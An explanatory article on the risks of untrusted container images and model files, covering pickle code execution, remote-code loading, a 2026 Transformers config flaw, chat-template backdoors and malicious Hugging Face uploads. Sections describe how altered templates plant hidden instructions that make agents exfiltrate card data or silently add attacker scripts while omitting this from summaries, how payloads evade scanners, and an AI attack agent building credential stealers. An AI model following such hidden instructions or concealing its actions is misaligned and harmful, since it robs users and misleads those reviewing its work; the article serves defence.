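# The risks of running container images and AI models from untrusted sources

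## What is downloaded and run when you use someone else's image or model?

Programmers now usually download a complicated program as a container image rather than install it piece by piece. The image is a packaged file system with settings, which contains the program and the libraries it needs, and they start it with one command. Similarly, people who want to run an AI model on their own hardware download one that a company, a university group or an anonymous user trained, along with the files that come with it. These images and models are artifacts, meaning things that people download in order to run them.

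A computer uses an image to start a container, which is one or more processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine. Docker, the company whose software made containers popular, calls a container a "loosely isolated environment". Many containers can run at once on one host, the real or virtual machine whose kernel they share. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and devices. Images come from registries, which are servers that store and distribute them. The best-known registry is Docker Hub, which is public. Models come from model hubs such as Hugging Face.

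An image built with one company's tools usually runs with another's, because Docker, CoreOS and others founded the Open Container Initiative in 2015 to write common standards. The initiative maintains one standard for images, one for distributing them and one for running them.

### Inside a container image

According to the Open Container Initiative's *oci image spec*, an image consists of a manifest, a configuration and a stack of layers.

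Each layer of a container image is an archive of changes to a file system. The bottom layer might hold a small version of Linux, the next one the Python language, and the top one the application itself. The computer applies the layers in order, and each one can add files or replace or delete those from lower layers. Most publishers build on somebody else's image, so anyone who trusts the finished image also trusts whoever made its base.

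The configuration is a short text file that names the start command, its arguments, the folder it runs in and the user account it runs under. It also sets environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. Some of these change how a program behaves, for instance by telling it where to look for libraries. The specification's sample configuration starts a program called `my-app-binary` under the account of a user named alice. If the image names no user, the account depends on the software that runs it, and Docker uses root, the administrator account. Whoever starts the container can override all of these settings, but images are designed to run without changes. Unless they are overridden, running an image means running a command that its publisher chose, usually under an account that the publisher also chose.

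The manifest lists the image's configuration and every layer, with the size and digest of each. A digest is a cryptographic hash that identifies one exact set of bytes. If a publisher offers an image for several types of processor, an index points to the right manifest for each type.

### Tags and digests

To fetch an image, Docker first requests the manifest from the registry and then the configuration and layers that the manifest lists. The Open Container Initiative allows a manifest to be requested by digest or by tag. A tag is a readable label such as "latest" or "v1.0". Docker fills in defaults for whatever the user leaves out, so `docker pull debian` fetches the image tagged "latest" from the debian collection on Docker Hub.

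A publisher can point a tag at new content at any time, whereas any change to the content produces a different digest, as Docker's *Image digests* explains. In one of Docker's examples, the tags `debian:bookworm` and `debian:latest` lead to the same image until Debian's next version comes out, when `debian:latest` moves to the new version and `debian:bookworm` stays on the old one. This makes it easy to get updates, but it also means that an attacker who gets hold of the publisher's account can point a tag at their own image, and everyone who pulls that tag afterwards will receive it.

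Docker checks each layer against the digest in the manifest, which catches damaged or substituted layers. But a user who requests an image by tag has no independent way of knowing which manifest to expect. In the Open Container Initiative's own illustration of the check, an untrusted registry supplies the manifest, and the layers will match a manifest that came from the same place. Users can tell that the registry has served a different image only if they already have the right digest from a source they trust.

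Docker warns that a user who fixes an image by digest stops receiving new versions, including security updates. One tag may also cover several platforms, so a developer with an ARM laptop and a server with an Intel processor can pull the same tag and get different images, each with its own digest. Inspecting the laptop's image therefore doesn't show what the server's image contains.

### From "docker run" to a running process

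When a user types `docker run` and the name of an image, the command goes to the Docker daemon, a background service that carries it out. Programs send commands to the daemon through a local connection called the Docker socket. According to Docker, the daemon runs as root unless the administrator has chosen "rootless" mode. Anyone who can send it commands can therefore start a container with write access to the host's entire file system, so Docker tells administrators to let only trusted users control the daemon.

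If the image is not yet on the machine, Docker pulls it and unpacks its layers to disk. On new installations, containerd, a program that manages images and containers, now does this. Docker (2025) made containerd's image store the default in version 29 of its engine, in November 2025, but upgraded machines keep the previous storage system until somebody switches them. Docker then creates the container, adds a writable layer on top of the image's layers and connects the container to a network. By default, the container can reach external networks through the host's connection.

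Containerd manages the container from creation to shutdown and hands the low-level work to another program, runc by default. According to Wiz, a cloud security company, runc sets up the kernel features that isolate the container and then starts its main process. This is an ordinary process on the host, but it has a restricted view of the machine.

The kernel restricts containers mainly through namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give a container its own view of the running processes, the network and the file system, so a program inside cannot see or interfere with processes in other containers or on the host. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic the container can use. These limits keep one container from using up resources the others need, but according to Docker's documentation they do not protect one container's data from another. Docker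 also removes most of the root account's usual powers inside a container. It can map that account to an unprivileged one on the host as well, but this is off by default.

All of these are rules that a single kernel enforces on its own processes. A virtual machine instead runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. *The Ideal Versus the Real* (2019) points out that the two designs expose different parts of the host to attack, including the shared kernel in the case of containers. A flaw in that kernel or in the software that sets up the container, or a careless setting, can allow a container escape, in which code in the container reads, writes or runs things on the host without permission.

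Sources disagree somewhat about how much protection this provides. Docker's documentation calls containers "by default, quite secure", especially if the processes inside do not run as root. Wiz's researchers say that containers are not a strong barrier and that nobody should rely on them alone. These judgements are more compatible than they seem, because the defaults work well against a legitimate program with a bug, or an intruder who gets inside a container and has to improvise, but less well against someone who built the whole image to exploit a known flaw in the host's software.

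### Inside a model repository

A model on a hub is a folder of files, or repository. The largest files by far hold the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training produced. A configuration file describes the model's architecture, including the type of neural network and the number and width of its layers. (These layers are stages of computation, unrelated to the layers of a container image.) The tokenizer holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into the units the model processes. Models meant for conversation also come with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, with markers showing where each speaker's turn begins. Some repositories also contain Python code, typically because the architecture is too new for the standard libraries to support.

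A repository name on Hugging Face, like an image name in a container registry, can refer to different files over time. A user who requests a repository gets the current state of its main branch unless they specify a commit, which is a recorded version with its own hash.

The loader is the program or library that reads all this into memory. Two widely used loaders are Hugging Face's Transformers library and llama.cpp, which runs language models on personal computers. A loader reads the configuration and builds an empty network with the shape it specifies. It normally does this with its own code, but Transformers can use the Python code in the repository if the user allows it. The loader then copies the weights into the network. Once the model is running, the software passes each conversation through the chat template and the tokenizer, and computes a reply.

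What the loader has to do with the weights depends on their format, and three formats matter most.

Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, has long used it for model files. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Some of those instructions call functions, so reading the file can run code.

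Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A Safetensors file contains a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The format has no instruction that calls a function.

llama.cpp and the applications built on it use the GGUF format. A single GGUF file holds the weights, the settings, the tokenizer and usually the chat template. The weights are often rounded to a few bits each so that a large model fits on a home computer. GGUF has no function calls either, but any chat template in the file is a small program, and the loader has to parse sizes and positions written by whoever made the file.

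Unlike a container image, a model loaded directly is not isolated by default. The loader runs under the user's account, with access to the user's files and passwords, unless the user puts it in a container or a virtual machine. Wiz found in its research on AI providers, including Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP, that they tend to run models and training jobs in containers on shared machines. An image may also contain a model, in which case a single download brings both sets of risks.

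### When an attacker's content can act

An artifact from a stranger has four chances to do harm between the download and everyday use.

1. Download and unpacking. The computer has to parse the manifest, decompress the layers and write out files whose names and contents the publisher chose. Docker's security documentation counts pulling and loading images among the inputs that could expose its daemon to attack, and since version 1.3.2 Docker has unpacked images in a process confined to one directory. A person who pulls an image only to look at it has already given it this first chance.

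2. Container start. Before the main process begins, software on the host prepares the container, and some of that work touches files from the image at a time when the restrictions are not yet all in force. Wiz found a serious flaw at exactly this stage in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. After the preparation comes the start command, which is the publisher's own code and needs no flaw at all in order to run.

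3. Model loading. A pickle file can call functions, Python code from the repository can run, and a malformed file in any format can trigger a bug in the loader.

4. Use. A program in a container can work on whatever files, keys and network connections the user has given it, for as long as it runs. A chat template runs again with each new message. The weights decide what the model answers and, where the model controls other tools, what it does with them.

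### Two settings

What an attacker gains depends on who owns the machine and who else uses it. When Wiz announced the NVIDIA flaw in September 2024, it gave two examples of the danger.

The first is the single-tenant workstation, a computer that only one person or organisation uses. In Wiz's example, a user downloads a malicious image from an untrusted source, perhaps after being tricked into it, and the attacker takes over the workstation. The damage begins with that machine and whatever its owner can reach from it.

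Wiz's other example is a shared environment such as a cluster under Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines. An attacker who has permission to start a container there breaks out of it and reaches the data and secrets of other applications on the same machine, or even across the cluster. Wiz considered this especially dangerous for a hosted AI service, which runs many customers' models or containers on shared machines. With secrets taken from the host, the attacker could target the service's control systems, and through them other customers' code and data. Where a service lets customers run their own images, the attacker can sign up and upload one without having to deceive anyone.

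A firewall that blocks every incoming connection does very little to protect a workstation from a malicious image or model, even if the workstation runs no web server. The user's own computer opens the connection to the registry or hub, so the firewall allows the download as it would any other. The downloaded code can then connect to its author, because containers have outgoing network access by default and a model loader has whatever access its user has. Wiz therefore told administrators to disregard internet exposure when deciding which machines to patch first, and to start with those likely to run images from untrusted sources. It warned that an attacker could trick a developer into running a malicious image, or could use existing access to a repository to replace images that people already pull, which requires no mistake by the user.

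## How can loading a model run an attacker's code?

A weights file in the pickle format is a list of instructions that Python carries out when it loads the file, so loading it can do more than copy numbers into memory. A model repository can also contain Python code for the loader to run. Attackers tried both methods on Hugging Face in 2026. In the same year, researchers published a flaw in Hugging Face's own library that let a model run code on users' computers without their permission.

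### Pickle files are small programs

Pickle has to work for almost any object, including types that libraries define, so it records the steps for rebuilding the object. A comment in Python's source code describes a pickle as "a program for a virtual pickle machine".

The pickle machine is the part of Python that carries out these steps, called opcodes. It runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It keeps its working values on a stack, a pile where opcodes can add values to the top or take them off. Most opcodes add a number or a piece of text, or combine several values into a list. The machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

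A few opcodes let a pickle file call Python functions. GLOBAL and STACK_GLOBAL import a function by name and put it on the stack, and REDUCE calls it with arguments from the stack, as Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PICKLEBALL* (2025). Libraries can use these opcodes legitimately to rebuild objects. A library's author can choose a function that rebuilds a certain type of object, such as one that reads weights from disk and returns them as a tensor, the array of numbers that neural networks compute with. When a program saves such an object, pickle records the function's name and arguments, and the pickle machine calls the function when another program loads the file.

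The file holds only the function's name, so the function must already exist on the computer that loads the file. This limits an attacker very little, because Python by default imports whatever function the file names. Python comes with functions that run shell commands, and with `exec`, which runs any text as Python code. An attacker can put a whole program into the file as text and have the pickle machine pass it to `exec`, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates with a harmless message. The manual for Python's *pickle* module opens with the warning "Only unpickle data you trust."

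Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) points out that Python runs a module's code when it imports the module, so GLOBAL can do damage by importing one, even without REDUCE. This helps an attacker only if the computer already has a module that does something useful to them when imported.

### A file that prints "hello"

Python includes a tool, `pickletools`, that lists the opcodes in a pickle without carrying them out. Here is its listing for a 29-byte file that calls the harmless function `print`:

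```
 0: c    GLOBAL     'builtins print'
16: (    MARK
17: S        STRING     'hello'
26: t        TUPLE      (MARK at 16)
27: R    REDUCE
28: .    STOP
```

Each line gives the opcode's position in the file, its one-character code, its name and any data that belongs to it. When a program loads the file, the following happens:

| Opcode | What the pickle machine does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
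|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL | Imports the module of built-in functions and fetches `print` | `print` |
| MARK | Adds a marker | `print`, marker |
| STRING | Adds the text "hello" | `print`, marker, "hello" |
| TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a group of arguments | `print`, ("hello") |
| REDUCE | Calls `print` with those arguments, so "hello" appears on the screen | `None` |
| STOP | Ends and returns the top value to the program | empty |

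The program receives `None`, Python's empty value, because that is what `print` returns. A program that was expecting a model will then fail, but the word has already been printed. Python's manual contains a file with the same structure that runs a shell command. Only the function's name and the text are different.

All of this happens while the program is loading the file, before the neural network has computed anything. Python doesn't check that the file is valid first. It interprets the opcodes as it reads them, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs explained in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. A harmful call therefore runs even if the file breaks off right after it, and the malicious models known as nullifAI got past a scanner this way in early 2025.

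An attacker can also add opcodes to a genuine file. Hugging Face demonstrated this with a pickle that held one sentence of text, inserting a call that displayed a message. Loading the file displayed the message and then returned the sentence unchanged. The same method would work on a real model, and the user would still get the working model they expected.

### Two malicious pickles from 2026

On March 27, 2026, somebody uploaded a fake version of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of language models, to Hugging Face. Its weights file was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that contained no weights, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's server that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

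The model stayed up for three days and was downloaded 108 times before its discoverers reported it and Hugging Face removed it. Hugging Face's scanners had either found no problem or not yet finished, and the discoverers blame an old PyTorch file layout that the scanners could not read. It is unclear whether the file harmed anyone, because some downloads may have come from automated systems and the discoverers do not report any machine that connected to the server. The uploader's organisation had "Testing" in its name and changed the repository 12 times in two days, so this may have been a trial run.

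The second case involved LoRA weights, which are small files of extra numbers that adapt an existing model to a new task or style. Someone who trusts the main model may add one without checking it. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a repository with two such files, both of them pickles. When Ali loaded them in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands that identified the user and the machine, collected environment variables (which often contain passwords and access keys), read system files including the list of user accounts, and made encrypted connections to outside servers.

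Ali reported the repository on May 5, 2026, when Hugging Face had already flagged it as unsafe but still let people download it. Its name suggested a test, and a security researcher would also run commands that identify the user to prove that an attack works. Ali still considers the behaviour malicious because the code collected data and repeatedly made outside connections, but describes data theft as only a possibility.

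Up-to-date PyTorch should block either payload. By default, versions since 2.6 call only functions on a short approved list when loading a pickle. But some people use older versions, and some libraries turn the restriction off because their models need other functions.

Pickle is also still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found pickle models in 44.9% of them. About 21% had no other format. Many of the others also had a Safetensors copy, and the Transformers library loads the Safetensors file if there is one, according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*. An attacker can prevent this by leaving out the Safetensors file.

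### Keras and other formats that can carry code

Keras, a library for building neural networks often used with Google's TensorFlow, has a feature called the Lambda layer. Most layers perform a fixed type of calculation, such as multiplying by a table of weights, but a Lambda layer runs any Python function that the model's author wrote. When the author saves the model, Keras can store the function's compiled code in the file, and a program that loads and uses the model then runs that code. The attacker doesn't need to find a useful function on the victim's computer because the file already contains one.

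Keras now has a safe mode, on by default, that refuses to restore such functions. At first, it applied to the newer `.keras` format but not to the older H5 format.

Kellas and colleagues list H5, pickle and TorchScript (a PyTorch format that saves a model together with its program) as formats that can run code during loading. They add that TensorFlow's SavedModel format and ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries, allow operations that an attacker could abuse in certain settings, but they knew of no real attacks. The security company Checkmarx built a demonstration TensorFlow model, saved in a legacy format, that ran a command when loaded and displayed the current user's name.

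Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page lists Keras exploits among the threats its partner Protect AI looks for. But almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues.

### Python files in the repository

When a repository brings its own Python code for an architecture that the Transformers library does not support, the configuration file, `config.json`, needs an entry that tells the library where to look. The entry is called `auto_map`, and the programming blog Clay-Atlas (2024) gives a harmless example for a modified version of the language model Mistral. One of its lines reads:

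```
"AutoModelForCausalLM": "modeling_bimistral.MistralBiForCausalLM"
```

The left side is the general command users run to load a text-generating model. On the right, the part before the dot refers to the Python file `modeling_bimistral.py`, and the part after it is a class in that file, which contains the code that defines the network. When a user runs the command, the library fetches this class instead of using one of its own.

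The library downloads and runs a model's Python file only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. With the default, `False`, the library is supposed to use only its built-in code. With `True`, it downloads the file and imports it, and Python then runs every statement at the top level of the file. An attacker's code can therefore run before the library has built the network or read any weights. The setting doesn't confine the code, so it can do whatever any other Python program could do on that computer.

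Reading the code first helps only if the repository's owner does not change it afterwards. Hugging Face therefore advises people who load custom models to specify a commit.

### An AI agent that stole its own operator's keys

JFrog, a company that sells security tools for software developers, found an attack of this kind on November 24, 2026, and published its findings the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes them in detail.

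A new account uploaded a supposed fine-tuned version of Meta's small language model Llama 3.2. The repository had an `auto_map` entry that pointed to the attacker's Python files, which run only if the victim allows remote code. As fallbacks, two pickle files carried the same payload, and the chat template was written to break out of the software that processes it. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the template, but some model servers process templates without that protection.

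The payload stole credentials. It collected environment variables, including those of the container's first process, and any Kubernetes access token. It also took an inventory of the machine and its graphics processors. It then used an access token inside the payload to upload the results to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its model servers connect to Hugging Face, as most must to download models, would have seen only traffic to a site it already allowed.

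The stealer first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the machine that had made it. It sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key, a database password and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that the author was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The agent had apparently been testing its work. The same data showed that it was running a phishing server and a pool of relays that hid the source of its traffic. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. Two weeks earlier, *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported findings by the security company Check Point on criminals who abused ARTEX agents.

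Five hours after the first upload, the account, under a new name, uploaded a fake Mistral model. Its code searched for the folders and database settings of what looked like a particular model-serving platform. The upload contained no weights, so there was no pickle for a scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no stolen data from real victims. The attack did little harm, but an agent had produced two different versions of it in an afternoon, and somebody could easily repeat it under another name.

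### The 2026 flaw that bypassed the consent setting

For about six months, a single line in a model's `config.json` could run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code` at its default of `False`, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. The user saw no warning or permission prompt. Many companies forbid `trust_remote_code=True` and consider models that load without it safe, but that rule would not have stopped this attack.

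The flaw, CVE-2026-4372, combined two features of the library:

1. When Transformers read a configuration file, it copied nearly every entry into its own settings. It did not exclude private settings that only the library itself was meant to change.

2. One of those private settings, `_attn_implementation_internal`, selects the code for attention, the step in which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Hugging Face had added a way to download faster versions of this code, called kernels, from its hub. If the setting looked like the name of a repository, the library downloaded the Python package there and imported it.

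An attacker could therefore publish malicious code in one repository and a normal-looking model in another, with the model's configuration pointing to the malicious code. The model's repository needed no Python or pickle files, so a user who checked it for them would have found none.

The attack worked only if the victim had installed an optional package, also called `kernels`. Underhill (2026) notes in *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* that Transformers does not include the package by default but that it is common on machines with graphics processors.

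Because of this condition, downloads of `kernels` are a better guide than downloads of Transformers to how many installations were open to attack. Pluto counted about 1.7 million downloads of `kernels` between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with about 232 million downloads of vulnerable Transformers versions, a number that news reports repeated. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so neither figure is a count of people. Pluto argues that the condition concentrated the risk on valuable targets, since machines with graphics processors often hold cloud passwords and training data. That is plausible, but Pluto points to no attack that used the flaw.

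Sources also differ on which versions had the flaw. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto traced the vulnerable code to a change in version 4.56.0, from August 29, 2025, and says earlier versions are unaffected. Pluto's narrower range is probably right because it is based on the change that introduced the flaw.

Pluto reported the flaw on February 23, 2026, and Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on March 4. The library now ignores the dangerous entries when it reads a configuration, and it requires `trust_remote_code=True` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto would have preferred a list of permitted entries to a list of forbidden ones, because the developers may overlook another dangerous setting.

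The problem was fixed quickly, but the release notes gave it one line and didn't say how serious it was. The public record appeared only on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up around 23% of weekly downloads. Anyone who used one can search their stored `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a downloaded model.

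In April 2025, researchers disclosed a similar failure in PyTorch. A crafted file could run code even when PyTorch loaded it in restricted mode. Pluto concludes that people should treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the settings, and keep important passwords away from the process that loads the model.

### What the code can do, and why the weights can be missing

In all of these attacks, the code runs with the loader's permissions, which OSV describes as "the victim's full OS privileges". On a laptop, those permissions usually cover the owner's files and login keys for other machines, but not administrator rights. If the loader runs as root in a container, the code does too, but it still needs a container escape to reach the host.

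An attacker can run code this way without supplying a working model. Transformers reads the configuration first, then imports any custom code, and only then loads the weights. Malicious code in a Python file can therefore finish running before missing weights cause an error. The calls in a pickle also run before unpickling returns anything the library could use as weights. The fake Qwen2 model needed a believable configuration only so that the library would open the weights file. That configuration specified 24 layers, for which the discoverers would have expected about 300 megabytes of weights, roughly 30,000 times the size of the actual file.

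A fake of this kind is easy to make, but it fails to load, and a user who investigates the error may discover the attack. To avoid this in its demonstration, Pluto added empty stand-ins for the functions that the library looked for in the malicious package, so the model finished loading without an error.

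## Can a model file that contains only data still do harm?

Safetensors and GGUF files contain no instructions to import or call Python functions, so the pickle attacks described above do not work with them. But these files can still harm their users. In November 2026, a researcher found five GGUF models on Hugging Face with chat templates designed to get attackers' code onto the user's computer, and two of the files contained malware. An attacker can also write a malformed file that exploits a bug in the loader, or train the model to behave harmfully.

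Choosing Safetensors over GGUF does not avoid the danger from chat templates. A Safetensors repository has the same kind of template in a separate file, which an attacker can alter just as easily.

### How a chat template adds hidden instructions

Most chat templates use Jinja2, a small programming language for generating text. The template runs before every reply, and it can go through the messages, test what they contain and insert text. These features have legitimate uses, such as describing tools to the model, but an attacker can use them to add an instruction that never appears in the chat window.

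Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define such a template with a formula, which in simplified form looks like this:

```
T′(m) = π + T(m)    if the user's latest message contains τ
T′(m) = T(m)        otherwise
```

Here m is the conversation, T is the original template and T′ is the attacker's version. The trigger, τ, is a phrase that the attacker expects users to type anyway, and π is the hidden instruction. When the trigger appears, the attacker's template puts the hidden instruction before all the normal text, including the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of whoever runs the model. Developers train models to give priority to instructions in that position.

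Without the trigger, both templates produce the same text, so someone who tries the model will notice nothing unusual. Someone who reads the template may also miss the change, because it takes fewer than ten lines and some templates have hundreds.

The template can add hidden instructions to a conversation without breaking out of the software that processes it. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted template engine that does not run on Python, so a template cannot run a shell command there. JFrog knows of only one flaw that let a GGUF file's template run code during loading. The flaw was in the llama-cpp-python library and was fixed in version 0.2.72 in 2024. Updating the library does not stop hidden instructions, because templates are designed to add text to conversations.

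If the model can only chat, the attacker has to mislead the user, for instance by having the model give wrong answers or recommend a harmful link. The danger is much greater if the model runs as an agent, with software that lets it execute commands, edit files or use a browser. The model can then carry out the hidden instruction itself, with whatever permissions the user gave the agent.

The security company Pillar Security demonstrated the method in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a demonstration on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, with a template altered to insert a malicious script when a user asked for a web page. Fogel also noticed that Hugging Face's website displayed only the template of the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and the altered ones after it. Hugging Face replied that this was a matter of how its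 site displays templates and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a popular program for running models at home, said that users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

### How reliably models follow the hidden instructions

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 downloadable models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger. In another test, the trigger "include references if relevant" made the template add an instruction to link to the attacker's site. The link could be visible, placed in an HTML comment that a browser would not display, or encoded.

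They also tested three of the models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks for agents, and measured how often the agents did what the attacker wanted.

| Test of the altered template | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of 18 models | about 90% | 15% |
| Visible link in the answer | 0% | 90% |
| Link in an HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
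| Encoded link | 0% | 67% |
| Agent does the attacker's task: GPT-OSS-20B | under 1% | 69% |
| Agent does the attacker's task: Mistral-8B | under 1% | 61% |
| Agent does the attacker's task: Qwen3-8B | under 1% | 19% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. With the trigger, Llama 3.1 70B answered only 0.2% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-4B still got 68% right. Qwen3-8B scored low as an agent because, in most of the failed attempts, it either thought only about the user's task or used up its text allowance before it finished reasoning, not because it recognised the attack. Fogel and colleagues argue that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit, but they acknowledge that they found only a correlation. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

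The choice of software made little difference. Three models ran on all four programs tested (llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang), and success rates stayed within 5% of llama.cpp's on average. This is expected, because each program produces the same text from the same template.

Common defences against prompt injection (malicious instructions in the emails or web pages an agent reads) did not help much either. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the altered template got Mistral-8B to use the attacker's tool in 83% of cases. Two defences reduced this only to 82% and 79%. A third reduced it to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks. These defences are meant to stop the model from obeying outside content, but the template puts the attacker's instruction among those the model is supposed to obey.

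Two demonstrations used real, unmodified agent software. In the first, a browsing agent bought items from a mock shop. The trigger was the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on a checkout page, so the user did not have to type anything special. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and (fake) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that did not reach the checkout, it sent nothing.

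In the second, a developer asked a coding agent to make a web application "production ready". The agent did so, but it also added a script from the attacker's server to the application and did not mention this in its summary. There were too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but they show that an altered template can cause an ordinary request to result in theft from the user, or from people who use whatever the agent builds.

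*BadTemplate* (2026) independently described a similar attack on models that sort text into categories, again by adding an instruction to the system prompt.

### Bytes after the last tensor

A GGUF file contains a header, the model's settings, a table of the tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) and then the weights themselves. According to Mintlify, the table gives each tensor's name, shape, number type and position. A loader uses the positions to find the weights and reads nothing else. The file can continue after the last tensor, where the model data ends, and no common loader warns about the extra data. An attacker can therefore append a program to the file without changing how the model works.

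The appended program does nothing by itself, because the loader never reads it. Something else has to copy it out of the model file and start it.

Safetensors prevents this. The first 8 bytes of a Safetensors file give the length of the header, which comes next. According to the source code in Docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, the loader accepts a file only if

```
8 + length of the header + end of the last tensor = length of the file
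```

where the loader counts the end of the last tensor from the start of the weights. Each tensor must also begin exactly where the previous one ends, which leaves no gaps between them. If somebody appends even one byte, the numbers no longer match and the loader stops with an error.

The library did not always check this. In 2023, Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues reported in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* that anyone could append data to a Safetensors file and it would still load. They were mainly worried about files that are valid in two formats, because two programs could read the same file as different models. The format's documentation now gives preventing such files as the reason for the rule.

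The rule cannot ensure that the tensors contain only weights. In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) hid 36.9 megabytes of malware in the weights of AlexNet, a 178-megabyte image-recognition network, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%. None of the antivirus programs on the VirusTotal website flagged the file. Small errors in the weights have little effect on a network's accuracy, so an attacker can replace the least important digits with pieces of a program. The file's length and layout stay the same, so a Safetensors file could hold malware in the same way. But this malware too is harmless until another program extracts it.

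### Five malicious models in November 2026

On November 26, 2026, a researcher working on the Malspark security project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five were malicious, all in GGUF format, and that they had been downloaded 2,428 times by the following day. The scan analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). Two accounts had uploaded the five models, and each used a different method.

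The account Mir2k combined a hidden program with an altered template. On November 22, it created 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and were named after models that people expected soon, such as "Qwen4-27B". The other two were for "uncensored" models, which are versions modified to refuse fewer requests. Mir2k uploaded these on November 22 and 24 with clean templates but with a Windows program at the end of each file.

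On November 26, Mir2k replaced both templates with new ones containing an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the command language of Windows. If the user ran that line, it copied the hidden program out of the model file and started it. A few hours later, Mir2k changed the templates again so that the line searched all of the user's folders for the model file instead of one particular folder.

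Anyone who checked the templates before November 26 would have found nothing wrong. People who downloaded a model before then have the malware on their computer but not the instruction that leads a user to start it. Mir2k also tried to hide the program from scanners. In one file, Mir2k put about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners use to recognise a Windows program.

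The program, called ollie, gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It steals passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, although KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it cannot read those protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. A Windows scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes. Ollie also marks itself as critical to the system, so Windows crashes if the user ends it.

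The other account, timdedid, targeted agents. It uploaded three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and advertised them for cybersecurity work. If the user's latest message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The user did not have to copy anything. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its effects are unknown.

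It is also unclear how often the model would have followed the hidden instructions. It has 1.7 billion weights, while the two smallest Qwen3 models that Fogel and colleagues tested have 4 billion and 8 billion. Those two were among the models that followed hidden instructions least often.

Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in the article, although its title refers to more than 2,400 victims. The two Mir2k models account for 1,946 of the downloads, and those from before November 26 did not include the altered template. Later downloads of these models could do harm only if a Windows user ran an unexplained command. The 482 downloads from timdedid could do harm only if the model was running as an agent with access to PowerShell. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be far below 2,428.

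The download count rose further before Hugging Face disabled the repositories, reaching 2,807 on November 28 (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). By the next day, KIberblick found all five disabled, but one of timdedid's files was still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. Disabling a repository also does not remove copies people have already made.

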